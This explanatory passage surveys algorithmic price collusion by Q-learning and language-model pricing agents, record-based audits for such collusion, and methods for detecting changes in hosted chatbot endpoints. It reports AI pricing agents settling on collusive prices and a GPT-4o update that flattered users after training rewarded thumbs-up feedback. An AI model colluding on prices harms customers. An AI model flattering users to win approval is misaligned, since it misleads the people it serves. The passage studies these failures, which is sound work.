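An average profit of 0.320, for instance, gives Δ = (0.320 − 0.2229) / (0.3375 − 0.2229), or about 85%, which was roughly the result in the main experiment. Across 10,000 combinations of α and β, with 1,000 sessions for each, Δ ranged from 70% to 90%. It fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. The zero point is approximate, because Δ is already about 12% if programs round the competitive price up to the next price on the list.

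Calvano and colleagues then removed the conditions that make punishment work. Programs without memory can't respond to a rival's price cut, and programs that give little weight to future profits aren't deterred by the response. In both cases profits fell close to the competitive level. With δ at 0.35, for example, Δ was 16%. This is good evidence that memory and the weight given to future profits contributed to the high prices, and critics have less to say about it than about what came next.

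### Forcing a price cut

The researchers let a pair of programs settle, then forced one to undercut the other for a single period, using the price that would earn it the most in that period if the rival did not change its price. The rival followed its own table throughout, and the forced program went back to following its own in the next period.

When one program cut its price, the rival on average cut its own at once, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The first cut lost money for the program that made it in more than 95% of cases. When both programs had been charging 1.78, the rival dropped its price to about 1.54 regardless of the size of the first cut.

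The test could have come out in other ways:

| After the forced cut | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The rival keeps its price up and the cut pays | The programs were missing an opportunity |
| The rival cuts, but the original cut still pays | The punishment is too weak to hold prices up |
| The rival cuts and both prices stay low | Punishment without forgiveness, or a fragile arrangement |
| The rival cuts, the original cut loses money, and both prices recover | Reward and punishment, or something that looks like it |

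Calvano and colleagues found the last pattern and concluded that the programs had learned to collude. They also addressed the objection that prices were just drifting back to a resting point. After a small forced price cut, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again. Prices that were only drifting back wouldn't first move further away, but a firm punishing a rival might well cut its prices this way.

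### How a program misses an opportunity

High prices can arise without any punishment. In the 2023 follow-up, Calvano and colleagues gave two firms identical products with a unit cost of 1 and a monopoly price of 2, and compared two ways of exploring. Some programs chose prices at random, as before, while others never did and instead started with every value in the table set far too high. A program of the second kind tries a price, earns less than the table's value for it, lowers that value and tries another price, until the values match what it has been earning.

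Even without memory, the programs with inflated starting values settled on prices well above cost, while those that explored at random came down to about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. With memory and enough patience, the random explorers earned more than 80% of monopoly profit and punished the forced price cut. The programs with inflated starting values did not punish the cut when they were memoryless or impatient.

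With the inflated values, a program can underrate a price because of what its rival happened to charge when the program tried it. Suppose the program tries 1.5 while its rival charges 1.2. It sells nothing and lowers its estimate of the profit from 1.5. If the rival later raises its price to 1.8, charging 1.5 would be very profitable, but the program may never try it again.

Abada and Lambin (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found something similar in another market, where programs traded a storable good, as a battery operator trades electricity. The programs quickly reached decisions that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin showed that poor exploration could produce these decisions without any sophisticated strategy, and that a regulator could improve the outcome by intervening while the programs were still learning. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that, for any number of firms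 and any finite list of prices, Q-learning firms with limited experimentation can lock in high prices. It also gives a minimum probability that they will, and classes one such lock-in as spurious.

So far this fits the original account, in which the forced price cut separates genuine cases from spurious ones. A more damaging objection is that the cut may not separate them.

### The same pattern without a strategy

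Den Boer and colleagues studied Q-learning with only two possible prices, where it is feasible to examine the strategies in full. They found that a substantial share of the high prices did not come from collusive equilibria. They also showed that non-collusive strategies can produce the same drop and recovery after a forced price cut.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested this with the original 15 prices. Before running controls, they trained 1,024 pairs of programs, switched learning off and repeated the forced price cut. They reproduced the published pattern. The rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs, and in 1,006 both programs returned to their earlier behaviour.

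One test forced a program to raise its price to the monopoly level. This is about the most helpful move a competitor can make, yet the rival program cut its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, from around 1.78 to 1.51. Epivent and Lambin had reported this reaction earlier, and Calvano and colleagues replied in 2023 that it was still genuine collusion, since some textbook punishment strategies also respond to any departure from the agreed price. That reply is fair, though they admitted the behaviour puzzled them.

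A return to earlier prices after a forced cut is weak evidence that two pricing programs have learned a strategy, because programs that have learned nothing often do the same. Once learning stops, each program is a fixed table, so the current pair of prices determines the next. There are only 225 possible pairs, so the prices must eventually repeat, whatever the tables contain. As a null model, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled the tables with random numbers and found that prices returned to their starting point after a forced cut in 70.4% of trials. With trained programs, prices returned in 99.2% of trials, so a return is only 1.4 times as likely with training as without it.

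Training did make the return faster, about 5 steps instead of 14, and more likely to end at a high price. But in 914 pairs all 225 starting points led to the same place, so these pairs would have recovered from any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues saw much the same thing in 92% of their sessions and interpreted it as a robust ability to restart cooperation.

The overshooting argument also looks weaker in this light. It counts against a smooth return, like that of the ball in the bowl. But a lookup table needn't be smooth, since two neighbouring cells can hold completely different prices.

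### Whether cheating pays

The forced cut has another weakness. Cheating may be unprofitable only because the cheater chooses a bad price when the rival punishes it. Suppose both firms earn 10 a period, and one is forced to cut its price and earns 13. In the next period the rival punishes, and the cheater, choosing from its own table again, picks a bad price and earns 5. Then both return to 10. The cheater has made 28 over three periods instead of the 30 it would have made without cheating. If a better price during the punishment would have earned it 8, its total would have been 31, and cheating would have been profitable.

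Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated each program's most profitable plan against its partner's frozen table. A one-period price cut lost money in 92% of pairs, as in the original study, but the most profitable plan raised profit by 17.5% on average. In all but one pair, at least one program could have earned more.

This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 results, in which about half the sessions ended with both programs playing a best response along the path they followed, and the average loss was 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier calculation checked only single-step improvements. Calvano and colleagues describe it as a comparison with the best response to the rival's final strategy, so that may not fully explain the discrepancy. The gain from cheating also depends on training. With the original stopping rule, the best plan gained 10.4%, but that figure comes from only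 five pairs. All these gains assume a rival that has stopped learning. A rival that was still learning might adapt before the cheating program had gained much.

Pairing programs from different training runs gives a clearer answer. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did this with learning still off. Their index measured prices rather than profits, on a similar scale from 0 for competition to 1 for monopoly, and it fell from 0.669 to 0.134. Calvano and colleagues had tried the same thing in 2020 with learning on. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time.

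What the programs had learned mostly didn't work against unfamiliar programs trained in the same way, which suggests that they hadn't learned a general rule such as "match any cut, then forgive". The table was large enough to hold such a rule, since Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote punishment strategies by hand that fitted into it. When they tested the trained programs against a rival scripted to cooperate until someone cheated and then punish forever, 77% of the programs undercut it within four periods.

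The evidence therefore favours the critics on the mechanism. The high prices are robust, and so is the rival's reaction to a price cut, which makes the crudest form of cheating unprofitable. But the learned behaviour seems to belong to the pair, and calling it a strategy that either program has is a stretch. Calvano and colleagues' best remaining evidence is that prices fell when they removed the programs' memory or patience. The 2026 audit doesn't explain that result because it kept patience at 0.95 throughout.

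Whether this threatens real customers is a separate question. In the 2026 journal version of *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel object that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria far too slowly to matter to a firm. The simulated competitors also have to use the same algorithm, with the same settings and price list, and start at the same moment. They suggest that firms would probably need an explicit cartel agreement to arrange all that. The collapse of collusion between programs that had not played each other before supports them. Their objection about speed may be weaker, because Calvano and colleagues cite work by Frick in which a different type of learning program colluded much faster.

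### Checking the records instead of the program

All these tests need the program itself, preferably frozen and in a laboratory. A regulator could demand the source code, but the code of a large neural network reveals little about how it will behave. Tests with made-up market data cover only a tiny part of what the program will encounter in practice, and a seller could hide the bad behaviour from them, as Volkswagen did with its diesel emissions. For these reasons, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes auditing a seller's records instead of inspecting the program.

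Their standard is that a seller is not colluding if its prices are roughly the best it could choose, given what its rivals charge and what customers want. They measure the shortfall by calibrated regret. This is the extra profit per round that the seller could have made, looking back, by swapping each price it used for some other price, wherever it used it. In symbols,

R = max over σ of (1/T) × Σₜ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)]

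where uₜ(p) = (p − c) × xₜ(p). There are T rounds, pₜ is the price in round t, c is the cost per unit and xₜ(p) is how much the seller would have sold at price p in that round. The swap rule σ assigns a replacement to each price, and the seller's regret is its gain under the best such rule.

Suppose a seller with a unit cost of 2 can charge 4, 5 or 6. Its sales, with profit in brackets, would be:

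| | Price 4 | Price 5 | Price 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy day | 9 (18) | 8 (24) | 5 (20) |
| Quiet day | 6 (12) | 2 (6) | 1 (4) |

Over five busy days and five quiet ones, the program charges 6 when busy and 4 when quiet, for an average daily profit of 16. Replacing every 4 with another price would lower profit. Replacing every 6 with a 5 would add 4 on each busy day, and half the days are busy, so the calibrated regret is 2 a day. The price of 6 is suspicious because the seller could earn more by undercutting.

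A weaker measure, external regret, compares the seller only with the best single price it could have charged every day. Here, always charging 4 or always charging 5 would earn 15, and always charging 6 would earn 12. The seller earns more than all three, so external regret does not flag it. The seller has information about which days are busy, and the profit from using that information masks the overpricing.

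Hartline and colleagues give a similar case in which one seller can recognise customers who won't pay much. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, in step with its rival. It would earn more by replacing 0.66 with 0.60, and this missed profit shows up in its calibrated regret but not in its external regret. The problem doesn't depend on private knowledge. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows that one seller can lead a rival running a common type of learning algorithm to high prices for a sizeable share of the time, while both keep their external regret close to zero.

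### Sales that never happened

The formula requires sales at prices the seller didn't charge, which the records don't contain. The auditor estimates them using the randomness in the program's own pricing. If a program charges 5 with probability 0.1 and sells 8 units when it does, the auditor enters 80 (8 divided by 0.1) for that round and 0 for rounds in which it charged another price. These entries average 8, the correct figure.

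In the 2024 version, this meant that a program had to give every price some chance in every round. Many honest sellers would fail, including some that avoid certain prices on purpose, for example by choosing 2.99 over 3.00. The 2025 refinement assumes the worst case for the seller at prices the program never tried. Since people don't buy more when the price goes up, sales at an untried price can't exceed sales at the next lower price the program did try. If the seller in the table had used 4 and 6 on busy days but never 5, the auditor would assume it could sell 9 units at 5, the same number it sold at 4. The estimated profit would be 27, but the true profit is 24. If this overestimate makes the seller fail, it can correct the figure by trying 5.

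Hartline and colleagues give a formula for the number of rounds that guarantees a reliable verdict. For a fairly easy case, with three prices up to a maximum of 1, each used at least a tenth of the time, a regret threshold of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 5.1 million rounds. A petrol station changing its price ten times a day would take about 1,400 years to produce that many. This is a worst-case figure and much less data may be enough in practice, but Hartline and colleagues recommend the method for online markets with very frequent sales.

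The audit also doesn't distinguish genuine from spurious collusion. A seller that keeps its price high to avoid retaliation has high regret, and so does one that never learned it could undercut. This is arguably an advantage for a regulator worried about customers, but it's a serious limit for an analyst who wants to know what a program has learned. Moreover, the audit covers only one run of the program. A seller that tossed a coin to choose between a collusive algorithm and a competitive one would pass if the coin picked the competitive one.

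### What the regulator doesn't know about costs

A high price may be competitive if the seller's costs are high. The regulator rarely knows those costs exactly, so the audit uses a range of costs and passes the seller if any cost in that range makes the seller's regret low.

Hartline and colleagues tested how much this matters in 2025. They simulated two sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2, both using a simple form of Q-learning with no memory of past prices. In most of the 100 runs of a million rounds each, the sellers settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65. The most profitable competitive outcome would have been 0.50 and 0.55. Without memory, the programs couldn't punish each other, so the collusion was spurious in Calvano and colleagues' terms.

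At the first seller's true cost of 0.1, the audit estimated the seller's regret at about 0.012, above the threshold of 0.006, so the seller correctly failed. But if the regulator thought the cost could be 0.3, the seller passed, because its estimated regret at that cost was only about 0.003. Nobody had lied about the cost; the program had the right figure from the start but ended up charging what a less efficient firm would charge.

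More pricing data wouldn't fix this, because the gap between the two estimates remained over longer runs. The regulator has to find out what the product costs to make. Hartline and colleagues suggest that software from an outside supplier could be required to log the cost each customer enters.

### Language models that set prices

Unlike Q-learning programs, which start with no information about markets, language models are trained on text that includes accounts of price wars and cartels. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found in 2024 experiments that pricing agents built on language models also settled on prices above the competitive level. Seemingly harmless changes in the wording of the agents' instructions could push prices higher. Hartline and colleagues list the work among studies that extend research on algorithmic collusion beyond Q-learning.

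Here the analyst has to ask when the learning took place. If prices are high from the opening rounds, the agents can hardly have learned to coordinate in that market, and the habit would have come from training or from the instructions. If prices climb over time, the agents may be responding to the past prices in their context window. If so, deleting those prices from the context should bring prices back down.

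Researchers could test language models with several of the checks that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used on Q-learning, such as pairing agents that have no shared history, forcing prices up as well as down, and adding a scripted rival. The argument from 225 price pairs wouldn't apply, because a language model doesn't choose from a small fixed table. It is still not known whether more complex learning programs acquire real punishment strategies, and as with Q-learning, a price drop and recovery alone won't settle the question.

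In principle, auditors can work from a seller's records without examining the program, but they need the probability of each price, which a seller using a language model may not have. The 2025 refinement estimates these probabilities from the prices charged over time. This requires the probabilities to change slowly, but a reworded instruction or a new model version could change them suddenly.

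## Hosted chatbots that changed: retraining, faults and perception

A language model accessed over the internet can change in either of those ways and keep its name. The name covers a set of weights, the servers that run them, the software that picks each word from the model's probabilities, and any instructions and settings the company adds before a user's question arrives. The company may also run several versions at once, on different kinds of chip. An outsider sees only an endpoint, the address where programs send questions and get answers.

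When a hosted chatbot's answers seem to get worse, the company may have retrained the model, or something may have broken in the systems around it. The chatbot may also be unchanged, and users may have started noticing flaws that were always there. Each explanation has had supporters since 2023, and outsiders have rarely been able to tell which is correct without the company's records.

### A test with only prime numbers

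*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. One task was to work out, step by step, whether a number such as 17,077 is prime. The March version answered 97.6% of 500 questions correctly, and the June version 2.4%. GPT-3.5, an older model, improved from 7.4% to 86.8%. The average length of GPT-4's answers fell from 821 characters to about 4, so the June version had stopped showing any steps.

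Many users already believed that GPT-4 was getting worse, and the paper seemed to confirm it. But Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a program that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When they tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version called almost all of them prime too, while the June version called almost every number composite, whether it was prime or not.

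Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the March version answers "prime" 97.6% of the time whatever the number, and the June version 2.4% of the time. The scores then depend entirely on which numbers the tester picks:

| Numbers in the test | March | June | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All primes | 97.6% | 2.4% | Collapse |
| Half primes, half composites | 50% | 50% | None |
| Random numbers from 1,000 to 20,000 | 13% | 87% | Huge improvement |

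About 11% of the numbers in that range are prime, so the March score in the last row is 0.11 × 97.6% + 0.89 × 2.4%, or about 13%.

A better measure of ability is

P(answers "prime" | prime) − P(answers "prime" | composite)

which is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that guesses. In this example it is 0 in both months. The habit had changed enormously, but the test gave no evidence that GPT-4 had lost an ability.

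Narayanan and Kapoor think this should be expected. A model gets its abilities from pre-training, which takes months and which companies don't repeat. Companies regularly fine-tune the model afterwards, training it a little more to adjust how it answers, and this can change its habits a lot. Narayanan and Kapoor's own test left out composites with a factor below 30, so the March version may still have been better at easy cases such as multiples of 3.

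The paper's result on programming had a similar problem. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as submitted fell from 52% to 10%, apparently because the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code. Chen and colleagues sent the whole answer, marks included, to an automatic judge, which rejected it, and they didn't check whether the code itself was correct. Still, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, the change would have broken a product built around the old format.

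The causes of some changes are still hard to identify. GPT-4 directly answered 21 of 100 sensitive questions in March and 5 in June. Chen and colleagues suspected a stronger "safety layer", which could mean new training or a separate filter in front of the model. The answers look the same in both cases.

None of this settles whether the users who complained were right. Willison (2023), a software developer, thought it more likely that the novelty had worn off and people were noticing more of the flaws. To test that idea, an analyst would need saved answers, new answers from the model to the same questions, and people to grade both sets without knowing which was which.

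### The update that flattered people

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI first attributed this to giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

OpenAI published a fuller account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

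A small change of weight can be enough. Take a user with a bad business plan, and two possible answers:

| | Main signal | Thumbs signal |
|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If the thumbs signal has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the candid answer scores 0.8 − 0.4w and the flattering one scores 0.6 + 0.3w. Training favours the candid answer when w is below about 0.29 and the flattering one when w is above that. These numbers are invented to illustrate how a slight change in the weights can reverse which answer training rewards.

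OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, and the evidence does not establish that the thumbs signal caused the flattery. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and each change had looked good when tested alone. Withdrawing the whole update removed the flattery, which is strong evidence that something in the update caused it. To show that the thumbs signal was the cause, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model with only that signal removed, and neither account describes such a run.

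Before release, the new version did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But no pre-release evaluation measured sycophancy, and the user trial relied partly on thumbs-up counts, so it was unlikely to catch a model that had learned to win thumbs-ups. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they were more concerned with its tone and style than with flattery. OpenAI released it anyway, and now says that was the wrong decision.

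OpenAI withdrew the update in two steps. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before every conversation, which removed much of the flattery. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. An outsider who saw the improvement before the restoration began could easily have concluded that a bad instruction had caused the flattery, when it actually came from training and the new prompt was suppressing it.

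From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* attributes this partly to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, a reward signal had accidentally favoured creature metaphors. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses did.

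With a gap that large, a change in users' preferences could look like retraining. If the Nerdy share had doubled to 5% and nothing else had changed, total mentions would have risen by about two thirds. That explanation is less likely because the habit spread to other personalities through a feedback loop in training and was still there in early tests of GPT-5.5.

### Three faults at once

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude also began to complain that its answers had got worse. This time the cause was not training. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three bugs that overlapped:

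| Bug | Began | Effect | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | 5 August | Some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer texts | 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Very unlikely characters became probable, such as Thai in an English answer | 2 September |
| Faulty word selection | 25 or 26 August | The software sometimes discarded the most probable next word | 4 to 12 September |

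The misrouting at first affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. If the right server answered 80% of test questions correctly and the wrong one 60%, misrouting 0.8% of the questions would lower the average score by 0.16 percentage points. That drop would be too small to detect on a test of 1,000 questions, where chance moves the score by about 1.3 points from one run to the next. Detecting it reliably would take nearly a million questions before the change and as many after it.

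Unlucky users had a very different experience because routing was "sticky", meaning that a user whose request went to the wrong server would probably be sent back there for follow-up questions. In the example above, that person would see a drop of 20 points while everyone else saw none, and both accounts would be accurate. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

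On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the misrouting much worse. At its peak two days later, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Complaints jumped, but Anthropic's engineers didn't immediately connect them with the change. By then the other two bugs were also active, causing different symptoms on different models and chips. An analyst looking for a single structural break in the combined complaints would have found several candidate dates and no consistent symptom.

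The word-selection bug was especially hard to find. A workaround had hidden it since December 2024, and it surfaced when engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. The bug could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. The standard evaluations missed the trouble, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

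The evidence that these were faults is good where undoing a software change removed the symptom. It is weaker for the word-selection bug on Sonnet 4, because Anthropic could not reproduce the bug on that model and rolled back the change as a precaution. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's statement that it never lowers quality because of demand.

### A habit that came from the settings

A similar episode in spring 2026 gives more reason to doubt that analysts can recognise a fault by its symptoms. Claude Code users complained for weeks, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again found three causes. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before answering. From 26 March, once a session had been idle for over an hour, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. On 16 April the company added an instruction to keep answers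 short, and when it later tested the system prompt line by line, it found a 3% drop on one evaluation.

These changes produced what looked a lot like a learned habit. InfoQ (2026) reported that Stella Laurenzo, a user, analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from studying code before editing it to editing straight away. Anthropic's account matches the main symptoms in that audit but doesn't confirm every detail.

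Willison (2026) wrote that the complaints were "grounded in real problems", but the problems were in the harness, the software around the model. Customers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface saw no change. This comparison is useful because it holds the weights fixed and varies what surrounds them. An analyst who had tested only the direct endpoint would have wrongly told the complaining users that nothing had happened.

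### Do two endpoints give the same answers?

Complaints and benchmark scores appear long after the change. Comparing answers is more direct. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes how to do this using only the model's answers. The auditor collects one sample of answers from the endpoint and another from a reference, which can be a published set of weights or the same endpoint a month earlier.

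Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so two samples will differ even if nothing has changed. What matters is whether answers from the two sources resemble each other less than answers from the same source do. Gao and colleagues measure resemblance by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token (a word or piece of a word). The distance between the samples is then

D = S(reference) + S(endpoint) − 2 × S(between)

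where each S is the average resemblance of two different answers, either from the same source or from different ones. This is a version of a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy. If the two sources are the same, D averages zero.

For example, suppose three answers from each source are:

| Reference | Endpoint |
|---|---|
| the cat sat | a cat sat |
| the cat ran | a cat sat |
| the dog sat | a dog sat |

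On average, two reference answers agree in 1.67 positions, two endpoint answers in 2.33, and a reference answer and an endpoint answer in 1.22. So D = 1.67 + 2.33 − 2 × 1.22, or about 1.56.

A permutation test shows whether 1.56 is large. Of the 20 ways to relabel the six answers, only the real labelling and its mirror image give 1.56, and the next highest value is 0.44. The p-value is therefore 0.10, which is inconclusive. In their simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with an average of ten answers each. They set the threshold so that comparing the reference with itself would exceed it only 5% of the time.

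With ten answers per prompt, the test's median power, or chance of catching a real difference, was 77.4% against altered endpoints, so a typical one would pass a single test almost a quarter of the time. Some of these endpoints used quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save money, and others added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text. Power was much lower against the mildest form of quantisation.

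The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps. It worked even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, because fine-tuning on one subject changes a model's answers on others. Because the test is so sensitive, a positive result doesn't show whether training or rounding caused the change.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models, whose weights are public. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision weights and a common lower-precision version, using a 1% significance threshold. They flagged 11 endpoints, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

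All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed the test. One was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, would have been. The difference could come from changed settings rather than a swapped model, since settings can also shift answers a long way and Perplexity's answers seemed less varied than the reference. A failed test doesn't necessarily mean worse answers, because distance was only moderately correlated with the difference in accuracy on programming tasks.

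An auditor who has the reference weights can use more precise tests. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts tests that compare whole distributions with checks that fix the random seed, the number that determines a program's "random" choices. Fixing the seed removes most of the randomness when the auditor compares an endpoint's answer with the one the reference weights should have produced.

### Watching endpoints every hour

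A single audit can miss a fault that lasts a week, so the newest methods aim to be cheap enough to run all the time. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" and look at the probabilities the model assigns to the first token of its reply, which contain far more information than the token itself. This method can detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues. However, only about 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, return these probabilities.

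They monitored 189 endpoints in this way for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. In one case the words changed but the probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software turned numbers into text. Usually there was no such clue to the cause, and the method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware.

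*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for endpoints that reveal only text. It uses prompts on which the model's two most likely tokens are almost exactly tied. At the lowest randomness setting, a model normally gives the same token every time, but on these prompts it varies between the two. Almost any change to the model breaks the tie. If nothing has changed and the tie is even, a prompt gives the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time. The probability that five such prompts all do so is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand, so 15 very short queries can be enough to raise suspicion that the model has changed.

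In 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints, this method found eight changes that lasted at least four days. According to a public changelog, one of them occurred because the provider, Together AI, had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. The endpoint's name had stayed the same.

Frequent checks bring back the problem of false alarms. Testing every hour at the 5% level would produce about 438 of them a year on an endpoint that never changed. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a method that adds up the evidence over time. It works roughly like a series of fair bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, the chance that the winnings ever reach 20 times the stake is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting goes on.

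In trials, their monitor detected a new model, new serving software and quantisation at the next check, but it took 18 checks to detect a small change in the randomness setting. Among live endpoints for the model Kimi K2, the one hosted by its creator, Moonshot, was completely stable, while the one hosted by DeepInfra set off an alarm at nearly every check. Asking whether an endpoint has changed may not be useful when it varies that much all the time.

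### Telling a trained habit from a serving fault

A detected change in the answers is therefore only the start. The most useful evidence comes from changing one layer and holding the others fixed, though almost every observation has an innocent alternative:

| Observation | Favours | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The same weights behave normally elsewhere | A fault or changed setting | The provider fine-tuned its own copy |
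| Restoring only the old weights removes the behaviour | A trained habit | Restarting the servers also cleared a fault |
| Bad answers cluster in certain sessions | A fault on some servers | A trial of a new model on some users |
| The behaviour appears in a later model too | A trained habit | Both models receive the same instruction |

The last alternative happened in 2026, when the instruction to keep answers short lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The goblins are better evidence of training because OpenAI could also identify the reward that had produced them.

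An outsider can measure whether bad answers cluster by session. Suppose 16% of answers are bad. If they fall at random, the chance that all ten answers in a session are bad is 0.16¹⁰, or about one in 90 million. If routing is sticky, roughly 16 sessions in 100 will be entirely bad. The analyst can test for clustering by shuffling answers between sessions. But giving a new model to a small group of users, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, produces the same pattern, so clustering shows that more than one system is running under the same name, but not how the systems differ.

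The content of a change in a chatbot's behaviour is weaker evidence of its cause than it seems. Thai characters in an English sentence looked like a fault and flattery looked like a result of training, and both readings were correct. But Claude Code's new tendency to edit code before studying it also looked learned, and that reading was wrong.

An outsider can run a model with public weights and check whether an endpoint departs from it, but usually has to rely on the company to learn what changed in a closed model. When Leshin and colleagues' monitor flagged an endpoint run by the provider Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had moved to another hardware supplier. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about changes the team had detected in 2025, but two didn't reply and the other two said they couldn't share the details.

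## Identifying the model behind an unnamed agent

An analyst who audits a chatbot's endpoint knows which model the company claims to run, but a website owner often doesn't know even that much about a visiting AI agent. An agent that opens a page to compare prices can look like an ordinary browser, and its requests don't have to identify its model.

The owner can still watch what the agent does. A behavioural fingerprint is a set of measurable patterns in behaviour that identifies a model or program without its cooperation. An analyst looking for learning might use one to find out which labels in a log refer to agents running on the same model, or as a baseline for spotting later changes. The published evidence supports the first use fairly well but is much less helpful for interpreting a change.

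### Clicks, scrolls and pauses

In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) added a short script to each page their agents opened to record clicks, scrolls, key presses and page changes to the millisecond. The agents ran on 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and several small open ones. All 14 used the same harness, which showed the model screenshots and carried out its clicks. Two of the four task sets involved answering questions from Wikipedia, and the other two involved finding products on Amazon. Each model attempted all 1,050 tasks once.

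The researchers then reduced each session to 41 numbers, such as:

- the time before the first action
- the average pause between actions, and how much the pauses varied
- how widely the clicks were scattered over the screen
- how far down the page the agent scrolled
- the share of key presses that were keys like Enter and Tab, not letters

Their best classifier, XGBoost, builds a long series of small decision trees. Each tree applies a short sequence of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the average pause was longer than four seconds, and each new tree corrects some of the earlier trees' errors. The classifier combines the trees' results into a score for every model and picks the model with the highest score. The researchers trained it on half the tasks and tested it on a quarter.

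They report accuracy as F1, which combines precision (the share of sessions attributed to a model that really came from it) and recall (the share of the model's sessions that the classifier found).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 75 test sessions came from one model, and the classifier attributes 60 sessions to that model, 50 of them correctly. Precision is 83% (50 of 60), recall is 67% (50 of 75) and F1 is 74%.

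The study's headline F1 of up to 96% is the score for one model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of Wikipedia questions. The full results also include a 97% for Qwen3.5-27B on the other set. The lowest single score was 45%. The average over all 14 models was between 73% and 79%, depending on the tasks, which is far above the 7% or so expected from guessing.

A model's skill had little to do with how easily it could be recognised. UI-TARS-1.5-7B answered only 3% of one question set correctly but was among the easiest models to recognise, with an F1 of 90%. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88% correctly and had an F1 of 69%.

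Pauses contributed most to the identification, so the classifier may have been recognising servers instead of models. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this by running three open models on two different serving programs. A classifier trained with one program and tested with the other still reached an F1 of 83 to 84%, compared with 94 to 97% when it was trained with both. They didn't vary the chips or the location of the servers, so a timing fingerprint may partly reflect the data centre.

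### How much of a session is enough

Identification takes longer than a quick visit. These are averages over the four sets of tasks:

| Events observed | Average F1 | Models with an F1 of at least 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27% | 2.5 of 14 |
| 50 | 56% | 8.5 of 14 |
| 100 | 72% | 13 of 14 |
| Whole session | 75% | 13.8 of 14 |

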